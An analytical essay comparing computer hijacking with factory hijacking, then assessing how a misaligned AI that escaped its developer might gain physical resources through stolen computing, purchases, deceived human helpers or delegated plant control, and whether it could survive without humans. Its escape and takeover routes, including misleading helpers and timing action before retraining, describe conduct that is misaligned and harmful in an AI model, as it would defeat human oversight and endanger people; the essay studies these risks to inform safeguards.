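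The ratios are only illustrative, and the argument applies to products made in large numbers. For a manufacturer who needs five of something, a flexible machine is usually cheaper.

An intruder could give the 1,000 robots a new task by sending them new software. The chain would still make the same thousand motions, though the intruder could make its controller run them at the wrong speed or skip some. The chain's owner has given up flexibility to get cheap output, so an intruder can do little to put the chain to another use.

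Factory workers, too, can make only what their machines allow. In the early 1970s Miklós Haraszti worked at the Red Star Tractor Factory in Hungary, where his colleagues secretly used the machines to make things for themselves. Haraszti (2017), in *Yes, We even Stole from Work under Socialism*, an extract from his 1972 book, calls these objects "homers". They included key-holders, ashtrays, dice, door bolts and knives. Workers made them on lathes, milling machines and borers, which can cut many shapes. He writes that people on conveyor belts or fully automatic machines could not make homers. This was partly because the line set their pace, but he also complains that the machines were so specialised that they determined what anyone could make.

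Some modern factories contain the equivalent of Haraszti's lathe. Drexler notes that computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can make one-off parts with very little labour once someone has programmed them in detail. A workshop full of these tools would be a much better target than a bottling line, but the intruder would still need someone to clamp the right piece of metal in place and remove the finished part, unless the workshop had automated those steps too.

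Drexler expects AI to design more specialised machines rather than fill factories with humanoid robots, which would be easier to redirect. If he is right, factories could become far more automated without becoming much easier to redirect.

However, a computer doesn't have to be flexible for an intruder to profit from it. Some computers contain chips that can only do the calculation needed to mine Bitcoin, which makes them about as specialised as a bottling line. An intruder who gets into one can replace the owner's payout account with their own. The machine then keeps making the same product, but the network delivers it to the intruder.

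### Server time and missing steel

A server's unused capacity can't be stored. If a processor is idle between two and three in the morning, the owner can't use that hour later, and a stocktake won't reveal that an intruder used it. A steel bar left on a shelf overnight can still be used the next day, and somebody has probably counted it, so its theft could be noticed.

Dodson and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers have little processing power to spare. A bottling line may be idle at night, but each bottle it fills for an intruder uses drink and a cap that the owner could have sold.

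Waste on the scale of cryptojacking would be hard to hide in a factory. Sysdig (2022) estimated that TeamTNT mined coins worth $8,100 and left its victims with $430,000 in cloud bills. If steel costs $800 a tonne, a thief who wasted a factory's steel at the same rate would use about 540 tonnes, or 22 lorryloads, to make goods worth the same as 10 tonnes of steel.

If the loss were spread over 10,000 factories, each would lose only 54 kilograms, which many of them might write off as scrap. But the thief would then have to collect about a kilogram's worth of goods from each of 10,000 addresses, whereas TeamTNT did not have to collect its coins.

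The comparison exaggerates one difference. The $430,000 is the price of renting servers, and much of that pays for equipment that still works after the thief leaves, whereas a factory can't recover the full value of wasted steel. The lasting loss from mining may therefore be much smaller than the bill.

Haraszti's colleagues avoided the problem by making homers in spare minutes and mostly from scrap, the time and material the factory was least likely to count. Haraszti thought the factory's real loss was the workers' time.

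### A coin payment and 50 tonnes of robots

A typical Bitcoin payment is a message of a few hundred bytes, and a Monero payment is a couple of kilobytes because it includes extra data to protect privacy. A home connection can send either in about a thousandth of a second. The message is about the same size whether a day's mining earned $10 or $10 million.

Suppose an intruder wants 1,000 robots weighing 50 kilograms each. Together they would contain 50 tonnes of material, and the factory would have to buy somewhat more to allow for waste. If each robot has 500 parts, the factory would need half a million, and running out of one type of motor could stop production. At 20 hours of assembly per robot, the work would occupy about 11 full-time workers for a year. With one robot to a pallet and 33 pallets to a lorry, the finished robots would fill 31 lorries.

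The figures for parts, hours and pallets are assumptions. A more automated factory would need fewer workers, but it would still need the 50 tonnes of material and somewhere to send the robots. The intruder would need twice as much material and about twice as many lorries to double the number of robots, but could double a payment without sending another message.

### Who sees the work

Physical production involves more people who might ask questions. Someone orders the materials, someone receives them, and others run the machines, check the stock, load the lorry and open the gate. If each of these six people independently had a one-in-five chance of noticing and reporting a problem, the chance that at least one would report it would be 74%. A second batch would give all of them another opportunity to notice.

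A server may have nobody nearby. Radiflow's *Detection of a Crypto-Mining Malware Attack at a Water Utility* describes the waste-water site where the company found a Monero miner in 2018. Mining made up about 40% of the network traffic and had raised the site's bandwidth use by about 60%. CIO Dive reports that five servers were affected. Nobody seems to have acted on the extra traffic until Radiflow connected its monitoring system, which flagged the first suspicious connection the same day.

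Radiflow also monitored the plant's controller and found no unexpected commands or changes to its settings. It started monitoring only after the miner was in place, so it could have missed earlier attempts. During that monitoring, though, the intruder used the servers and left the plant's machinery alone.

Witnesses protect a plant only if they can tell that something is wrong. SCOPE's machinists apparently suspected nothing because they thought the order was ordinary. An intruder who got a false order into a factory's records might get the staff to fill it, at least until someone checked who was paying for it.

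### One plant at a time

TeamTNT earned about 81 cents per hijacked system, which added up only because a program did the break-ins. Automating break-ins requires the target machines to be alike. In Dodson and colleagues' comparison of past mass attacks, the successful ones reached many similar devices that responded predictably. Industrial controllers are much more varied.

Controllers of the same model may also do very different jobs. Brodt (2023) explains in *A Brief History of ICS-Tailored Attacks* that attackers usually have to gather information about a particular site and learn how its process works. *XPhysICS* (2026), a study of how far knowledge of one plant applies to another, gives the example of making a tank overflow at one stage of water treatment. Another plant may have the same types of pump, valve and tank, but the same commands would not necessarily have the same effect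 there.

The Christian Science Monitor describes Stuxnet as having three layers of software: one that could work with any controller, one for Siemens equipment and one for the centrifuges at Natanz. It concludes that attackers could adapt the underlying system to any industrial process. That may be true of spreading and hiding the software, but intruders who wanted a factory to make goods for them would still have to write the layer specific to its process, and write it well enough to keep the plant running.

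Plants may also become more alike. In 2020, Dodson and colleagues found a lack of criminal interest in industrial equipment, but they expected the equipment to grow more similar to ordinary internet-connected devices and so more attractive to criminals. The attacks Claroty has counted since then suggest the 2020 finding may already be out of date. More uniform controllers would make attacks easier to spread, but they wouldn't bring the products of many plants together in one place.

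### Why "information can be taken, matter cannot" is wrong

Computing uses a great deal of matter and energy, so intruders who hijack computers take more than information. A server that draws an extra 300 watts for a year uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours, and a coal-fired power station burns more than a tonne of coal to generate that much. As Anna Belak of Sysdig explains, cryptojackers leave their victims to pay for the servers and power. The electricity company supplies whatever the server draws, whichever program is using it.

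Thieves also often steal physical goods. The cargo criminals of 2025 needed only a convincing identity and a lorry. Sometimes no hacking is needed. Proskauer's *Hallmark Win in Greeting Card Trademark Dispute*, a law firm's summary of an American case, describes greeting cards that were supposed to be destroyed. A company called Northstar sold them intact to a logistics firm, which sold twenty trailer-loads to a dealer. The dealer was selling them to the public when Hallmark objected.

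Hijacking generally benefits an intruder when the owner already supplies the inputs and an existing delivery system will take the output to any address the intruder gives. Computers on the internet nearly always meet both conditions. Finished cargo meets the second, because drivers deliver it to the address on the paperwork. Most factories meet neither for an unauthorised product, because they buy materials and arrange deliveries to fill orders that someone expects to be paid for.

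Under this rule, some factories might be exceptions. A highly automated workshop that accepts designs online, keeps its own stock of material and posts the parts to customers would meet both conditions. Payment would be the main remaining check. An intruder who could mark an unpaid order as paid might receive real goods without touching the machines' controls, so the scheme would be as much fraud as hijacking.

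### Which factors matter most

The main reason is probably that intruders can retrieve a computer's output over a network, but not a factory's. Natanz already had the tools and material Stuxnet's creators would have needed to profit from it, but they had no way to get the product out over a network. Home 3D printers are flexible, already loaded with plastic and in some cases easy for intruders to reach, but their products stay in other people's homes.

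Inputs determine how long production can continue. An office printer can print an intruder's leaflets until the tray is empty, and then somebody has to buy more paper. A server mining cryptocurrency can run for months without anyone ordering anything.

Copying explains why hijacking computers is so common, since most hijacked machines earn intruders very little. Copying matters less for a powerful AI server, since access to just one may be worth a lot. Flexibility mainly determines how many different things an intruder could make.

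Detection seems to be a weaker barrier than one might expect. The Christian Science Monitor reports that Stuxnet's sabotage passed for ordinary mechanical trouble for more than a year. Production would be harder to hide than sabotage because it uses materials and leaves goods behind, but an intruder who could solve the delivery problem might well go undetected long enough to use the solution.

### Whether successful cases have gone unseen

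A factory that secretly produced for an intruder might never appear in any public record, because its owner may not know or may keep quiet.

This can happen when manufacturers make more than a customer ordered. Fortune's *Fighting brand ripoffs* (2006) describes unauthorised production by authorised contractors as a problem that brand owners often face "but seldom acknowledge". Its example is Horace Chang, who had a licence to make New Balance shoes in China. *How New Balance Ran Into a Wall in China* (Cendrowski, 2016) reports that the company told Chang in 1999 to cut back on a popular line, and that he responded by ordering materials for 450,000 pairs. New Balance sued, but Chinese courts sided with Chang, partly because the company had ended its licences with his Hong Kong business but not with his factory.

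American law has a separate category for this practice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Trademark Counterfeiting*, an entry in a manual for prosecutors, gives the example of a manufacturer that has permission to make 500,000 umbrellas under a brand name and makes another 500,000 without permission. Congress chose not to treat such extra goods as counterfeits under the criminal law the entry describes.

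These manufacturers ran their own factories, so they misused a brand rather than hijacking machines. Homers, which workers make for themselves with their employer's equipment, are closer to hijacking. *In praise of work on the side* calls the practice universal and notes that many languages have a word for it. The French have called it *perruque* ("wig") since the mid-19th century. In 2009, shipyard workers in Gijón, Spain, made slings and rocket launchers this way.

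Workers often use factory machines for covert production, usually on a small scale and sometimes with their bosses' knowledge, so the claim that such production is almost unknown is too broad. There are, however, no recorded cases of it by someone who controls the machines from a distance. This difference fits the explanation, because workers can load a machine with scrap and carry the result home. Haraszti notes that a homer, an object a worker made for himself, had to be small enough to smuggle out, and that some that were too big lay in lockers for years.

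Decoys and hacker forums give good reason to think that remote cases are rare as well as unreported. Decoys record successful intruders as well as clumsy ones. Trend Micro recorded everything that happened during 30 intrusions into its decoy factory and saw no attack designed for industrial equipment. The hacker forums are also useful because people often discuss or advertise a method there before anyone catches them using it. Neither source provides much evidence about highly skilled intruders, who can avoid decoys and don't need public forums.

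If each remote hijacking of a factory had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that 60 hijackings would all stay secret would be about one in twenty. If the chance of becoming public were only 0.5%, the same would be true of 600 hijackings. The true percentage is unknown, but because no case is publicly known, it is unlikely that thousands of factories have secretly worked for outsiders, though a few dozen could easily have escaped notice.

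### Whether criminals simply prefer money

Most criminals want money, which they can use to buy goods. Someone who has mined $8,100 of Monero can order a 3D printer. The record may therefore show that intruders have had no reason to make a factory work for them, not that they were unable to.

Criminals seem to have little interest in hijacking factories, partly because it is difficult. Trend Micro could identify a criminal purpose in 13 of the 30 intrusions at its decoy, and each time it was to make money, directly or indirectly. Dodson and colleagues found little criminal interest in industrial systems of any kind. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) divides an attack on a plant into two stages. In the first, intruders can use ready-made tools to enter ordinary Windows computers. In the second, they have to find their way to the control equipment. The paper argues that attackers with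 few resources largely ignore the second stage because it takes more time and money. If getting saleable goods from a plant were as easy as mining coins on a server, some attackers would probably try it.

Criminals are also willing to deal in physical goods. North American cargo thieves stole finished products to sell, including ones as ordinary as energy drinks. To make the same products in a hijacked plant, they would have had to arrange the materials and production first, and would still have needed to hire a lorry to move the goods.

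Governments are a better test because some want particular products and can fund long operations. In 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over intrusions into companies that made or developed parts for an airliner engine (*Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*). According to the indictment, the operation lasted from January 2010 to May 2015, and two employees at a French manufacturer's office in China helped. A Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable engine at the time. The hackers allegedly sought technical and business data, and the announcement mentions no attempt to have a factory make parts for them. The department noted that the defendants are presumed innocent.

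If the charges are accurate, people who wanted engines and had years of access to companies that made engine parts chose to take information. This fits the delivery explanation, since designs can be sent over a network. But it doesn't fully answer the objection about motive, because China had its own factories, so designs may have been more useful to it than a few stolen parts.

A clearer test would be the case of someone who wanted goods, couldn't buy them and had no factory, such as a government under strict sanctions or conceivably an AI system without a bank account. Libya was close to this position in the early 2000s. It couldn't openly buy centrifuges, but it could pay A. Q. Khan's network, which ordered parts from SCOPE under a false description.

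## What a misaligned AI could obtain by hijacking, buying or persuading

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, would probably start without the money, government and seaports that Libya had when it ordered centrifuge parts through Khan's network. To get physical things such as its own processors, a power supply or robots, it could hijack machines, buy goods, get people to help, or wait for machines that need less human help. None of the incident reports on ROME, OpenAI's agents or Anthropic's models describes an agent seeking physical goods, so the evidence about these options comes mostly from human criminals, a new business that lets AI agents hire people, and forecasts.

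### Running on stolen computing

With stolen computing power, the AI could run outside its developer's servers at somebody else's expense. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that a program needs almost no supply chain or raw materials to spread from one machine to thousands, as long as the machines already exist.

The main limit is hardware, since a large model needs a data-centre server, or dozens of gaming PCs that together would take minutes to produce each answer. That limit may not last, because Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a future kind of AI, closer to the human brain than to a language model, could match a person's ability and speed on one gaming graphics card. Hijacking 32 gaming PCs would then provide 32 fast copies rather than a single slow one. A commenter on the post replied that developers would first spend more than a year building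 weaker, less efficient versions that need far more computing.

Even an efficient AI would depend on the owners of the machines, who pay for the electricity and can switch the machines off. It would also need somebody at the site to replace a burnt-out power supply, which no program can do.

### Turning computing into money

Mining would bring in very little per machine. At TeamTNT's average of 81 cents per hijacked system, an AI would need about 123,000 systems to pay for one $100,000 humanoid robot. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses that price as a round figure and gives a range of roughly $30,000 to $150,000. Reselling stolen AI access at Bizarre Bazaar's discounts would be more efficient than mining, but paying for the same robot this way would leave victims with bills of $167,000 to $250,000, which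 could expose the theft.

An AI that could do paid work would earn more. If one copy did online work worth $20 an hour around the clock, it would earn $100,000 in about seven months, and 20 copies would earn it in 11 days. This assumes a steady supply of clients who pay in full and an account that can receive the money. During one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 could not raise enough to pay for a phone number, but that was one failure by a model given a different task, so it is weak evidence of what later models could do.

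Money is useful to an AI only if it can find someone willing to sell to it.

### Buying from ordinary manufacturers

An AI that orders goods from a factory avoids most of the obstacles to hijacking one, because the manufacturer arranges the materials, labour and delivery. It might buy openly through a business that already lets software place its orders, or through a front company whose human staff sign the contracts and take delivery.

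A thousand humanoid robots would cost between $30 million and $150 million at Forethought's prices. At best, Kimwolf's two million devices might have earned $6 million a month from relaying traffic. At that rate, a botnet of the same size would need five months to earn enough for the cheapest robots and just over two years for the most expensive. The order would also be conspicuous. When Forethought wrote its essay, manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total, so a thousand would have been more than 1% of all those ever made.

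The Libyan order showed that a factory may fill a deceptive order without understanding it, but that a purchase involving many people can still be discovered. A buyer also depends on the supplier after the purchase, because robots need spare parts and processors wear out.

### Hiring or deceiving people

AI agents can already hire people for physical errands. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents offer jobs such as deliveries and in-person checks, and pay when the work is done. By March, its operators claimed that it connected agents with hundreds of thousands of people.

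The early results were poor. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, reports that the site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers when researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. It had about 70 AI agents. One agent offered $40 for collecting a parcel from a post office, and 30 people applied, but the job was still not done. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter looking for work there and earning nothing. These reports date from the site's first weeks, and a marketplace with so few employers would disappoint most workers whether the employers were people or AI agents.

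A misaligned AI could hire people to do what a hijacked 3D printer can't, such as taking the finished part off the plate and mailing it. But at $40 a visit, this makes sense only if the part is worth far more than the $2 of plastic in it. Hiring people is more practical for a few valuable jobs, such as installing a server or signing for a delivery, than for thousands of small ones.

People can also refuse, do the work badly or tell somebody about it. An AI could give each helper a harmless-sounding reason, as Tinner did with SCOPE's machinists. But the more jobs a project has, the more likely helpers are to discuss the work with each other or ask who the customer is.

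### Being given control by the owner

If an owner puts an AI system in charge of a plant, the system gets most of what Stuxnet's creators lacked. It can order materials, schedule the machines, direct the staff and book lorries as part of its job. It doesn't have to break in, and people expect it to give instructions.

Small trials of this have started. In its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, RentAHuman mentions "operational experiments like an AI-managed laundromat" but gives no results.

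Owners will hand over more important sites only if they expect to profit. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicts that AI companies, chip factories and makers of chip-making equipment will race to automate their work as soon as AI can handle it. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

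A misaligned system that controlled a plant would still not own the plant's output, which customers are waiting for and someone expects to be paid for. If it wanted some of the output for itself, it would have to take it from stock, where an accountant might notice the loss. Haraszti's colleagues faced a similar limit and had to make their homers, the objects they made for themselves, out of scrap. An owner who also leaves the stock counts and accounts to the same system gives up that protection.

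Taking control back may be difficult. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson point out that companies have already redesigned warehouses and ports around what machines do well. They expect staff in automated workplaces to lose the practical knowledge needed to run or even supervise the process. Shutting down a fleet of robots might mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. They have a reason to stress such dangers, because they are starting a research laboratory for robot safety, but a plant that has dismissed its operators can't return to manual work overnight.

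### Waiting for better robots

An AI could also wait until general-purpose robots can load machines, carry parcels and repair one another. Hijacking them would then give it physical labour that hijacked vacuum cleaners can't provide.

It is unclear how long the AI would have to wait. Alt and colleagues report that AI models trained on large and varied collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks. They also mention a newer model, π0.5, that performs impressively in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. This is progress, but repairing a power station is much harder than tidying a bedroom.

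Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developer may retrain it, replace it with a newer model or discover its goals before the robots are ready.

### Would an AI that killed everyone survive?

An AI with computing, money and hired help would still depend on the people who run power stations and chip factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has described a scenario in which everyone on Earth falls dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, objects that an AI that caused this would probably doom itself, because the electricity grid would fail and nobody would make new parts. It puts the lifetime of a GPU at five to seven years. Only a few companies carry out each step in making replacements, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

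AI Impacts considers several replies. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it couldn't be sure of success without practice. People would also notice an AI making chips or running its own grid more easily than they would notice that its goals were wrong. The AI might persuade or force the right engineers to help, but it would need all of them, and they are spread across the world. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its survival, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

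A reader objected that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. Byrnes offers some in his own work. He expects that some AIs will be able to survive indefinitely without people almost as soon as AI with general human-level ability exists. He estimates that the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AIs.

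Byrnes defended this in the comments on his post against a critic who thought that robots and solar-powered chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry. He asked the critic to imagine that everyone has died, leaving one very capable AI on a chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots salvage more chips and panels from empty houses and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years and, he claimed, GPUs can last for decades. Robots that students built for $20,000 can already cook a meal. A chip industry could come much later and use simpler, slower machines that would not be profitable today.

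The critic answered that the grid would collapse within days. When Byrnes pointed out that his AI didn't use the grid, the critic accepted that it could rebuild supply chains, painfully and slowly. Earlier in the discussion, the critic had estimated that AIs might need 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. In a related exchange, another commenter suspected that each generation of scrap-built robots would be less reliable and precise than the one before, so the process would never get going.

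That last objection is the most serious. Suppose one robot needs two months to build another and lasts six. It can build three before it fails, so the population grows. If the copies last only one month because salvaged motors wear out quickly, each finishes half a replacement, and the population dies out. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about which case is closer to the truth.

How long the chips last also matters. If the number of robots doubled every year, two would become a million in 19 years. That would be soon enough if GPUs last for decades, but probably too late if they fail after five to seven years, unless chips in storage last much longer than those in use.

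Byrnes doesn't think the question settles how dangerous AI is, because an AI could also gain power while people are alive and let them build chips and robots for decades. We can also learn little about hijacking from his salvage scenario, because no one would be there to object when robots collected solar panels from empty streets.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview, she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that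 it never happens.

#### Hands

Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots have good enough bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, the interviewer, mentioned an argument by Brooks that engineers lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. She added that others expect different sensors to make up for this, as lidar and radar do in self-driving cars.

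Cotra thinks the robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots useful without new hardware. Manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. She wants to know whether $100 million could buy a really good robot hand. If it could, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. Lee conceded that clumsy robots could still do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

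#### Repair

Lee considers durability just as important. He compares a human body, which can work for decades, with a costly prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. Six years before the interview, he wrote that Starship's small wheeled robots, which deliver lunches, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common, and he suspects maintenance and thin profits are part of the reason.

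Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once people agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that this works for manufacturing costs but not for repairs. For example, if factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled production annually, the total made would pass 100 million in the 14th year. If each robot broke after a week and nobody repaired it, the number in working order would not reach 100 million until about the 20th year, when factories would be making more than five billion a year. Nobody would pay for that, so production would stop doubling long before then.

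Starship is weaker evidence about chip factories than about lunch deliveries because, as Collier pointed out, automating a chip factory could be worth far more. Lee wasn't convinced. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that the real shortage is of experts.

#### Tacit knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

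Cotra answered that companies would by then have trained AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. She added that the systems might also be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her forecast relies on large gains in general intelligence as well as on automation, so anyone who doubts those gains should expect a later date. Collier objected to the first answer because the supply chain includes thousands of obscure components, and few companies have much reason to train an AI on each of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those components.

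#### People with earpieces

Cotra and Lee both expect AI to be able to run things by directing human workers long before robots can replace those workers. Cotra described workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them, so that they need no expertise. Lee thinks a whole society could in principle work like this a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would accept it.

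Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many human workers the AI would need. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thought tens of millions more likely, although he was unsure of the figure. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would have to be there for the last 1%, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

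Lee's point about places is persuasive, because the jobs that remain after automation will be scattered as well as few. This scattering also makes coercion harder, since an AI would have to control people in thousands of locations. But both sides gave spoken estimates, and neither had a count of the jobs involved.

### When factories would become easier to hijack

Self-sufficiency is a demanding standard, and factories could become easier to hijack well before AI systems meet it. Forethought divides the growth of an AI-run physical economy into three stages, and at each one we can ask what would still protect a plant. The last column below applies the six questions from the start of the report and is not Forethought's.

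| Stage | Who does the physical work | Forethought's estimate of growth | What would still hinder a hijacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following an AI's advice | Output rises about tenfold, once | Workers' suspicions, materials, specialised machines |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots | Robots double in roughly a year at first | Materials, owners' records, specialised machines |
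| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks | Perhaps only digital security |

In the first stage, the workers' habits change but the machines stay the same. Today a machine operator who gets an odd instruction can ask the supervisor to explain it. In a plant where an AI directs everyone's work in real time, people would be used to doing tasks without knowing the purpose. An intruder who controlled that system could have them load material, clear finished parts and put boxes on a lorry. This stage needs no new robots, so the contrast between computers and factories could start to weaken quite soon.

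Forethought gets its tenfold estimate by multiplying three smaller ones. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones might double the manual workforce. Together these give a factor of 9 to 12. The calculation assumes that AI advice could bring nearly everyone up to the level of the best, which seems optimistic for firms that differ in machinery as well as management.

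In the second stage, robots would do the loading, unloading and carrying that a hijacker now needs people for. Materials would still cost money, and taking goods would still leave gaps in the stock. If Drexler is right about specialised machines, many plants would also remain hard to redirect. A site full of humanoid robots and flexible machine tools would be the easiest to misuse.

Forethought's estimate of about a year for the first doubling is tentative. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. American manufacturers produced about half as much value in 2022 as their buildings and machines were worth, from which Forethought infers that the equipment could reproduce itself in two years. It then assumes that AI management would at least halve that time. But much of what those manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that can't build anything. Elsewhere the same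 essay puts the initial doubling time at "a few years", which is probably the safer estimate.

The third stage is the most speculative. If very small machines could build almost anything from local materials on command, a factory would be as general-purpose as a computer. Forethought bases its doubling time of days or weeks on fruit flies and other animals, which show that fast reproduction is possible but not that engineers can build a useful equivalent.

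Today's factories are still some way from the second stage. Cotra mentioned almost fully automated plants where someone still has to pick things up and put them down, and an operator still has to change some parts on KHS's automated bottling line. Lee expects this pattern to last, because a cheap specialised robot can do most of a task if a person sets the box of parts beside it. He would so take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as the main sign that he is wrong. Cotra would count any machines that take over human tasks, not only humanoids.

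### How much reassurance the contrast offers

The scarcity of hijacked factories suggests that an AI that escaped its developer would gain physical capabilities more slowly than it gained computers. Kimwolf once took over about two million devices within a couple of days, and nobody is known to have gained factories nearly that fast. An escaped AI could spread to other computers quickly, but it would then have to raise money, place orders and find helpers, which takes time and leaves invoices, deliveries and witnesses. Byrnes's critic concluded from this that measures to keep AI systems under control are more likely to work if an AI outside its developer's servers can achieve little in the physical world.

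This is only partly reassuring, because an AI could have power over people while still depending on them. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while relying on people for important physical tasks, as human rulers do. For such systems, persuasion and money would matter much more than the ability to operate a bottling line.

If chip makers and power companies train AI systems to run their plants because it saves money, the systems would learn to make chips or run a grid openly and with everyone's approval. The argument that people would notice an AI learning these skills holds for one that builds its own plant in secret, but not for these systems. Ordinary investment would then remove the physical barrier, even if AI got no better at hacking.

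Delegated control deserves more attention than hijacked machinery because it offers an AI the most and owners have a commercial reason to grant it. It is also the easiest option to limit, because each step needs an owner's decision. An owner can keep staff who know how to run the plant, and can have someone other than the AI count the stock and approve payments.

Cotra suggests tracking how many people the world's AI systems need to keep running. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to support an AI takeover. She wants someone to replace her guess with a count of the people, machines and power stations at every step of AI production.
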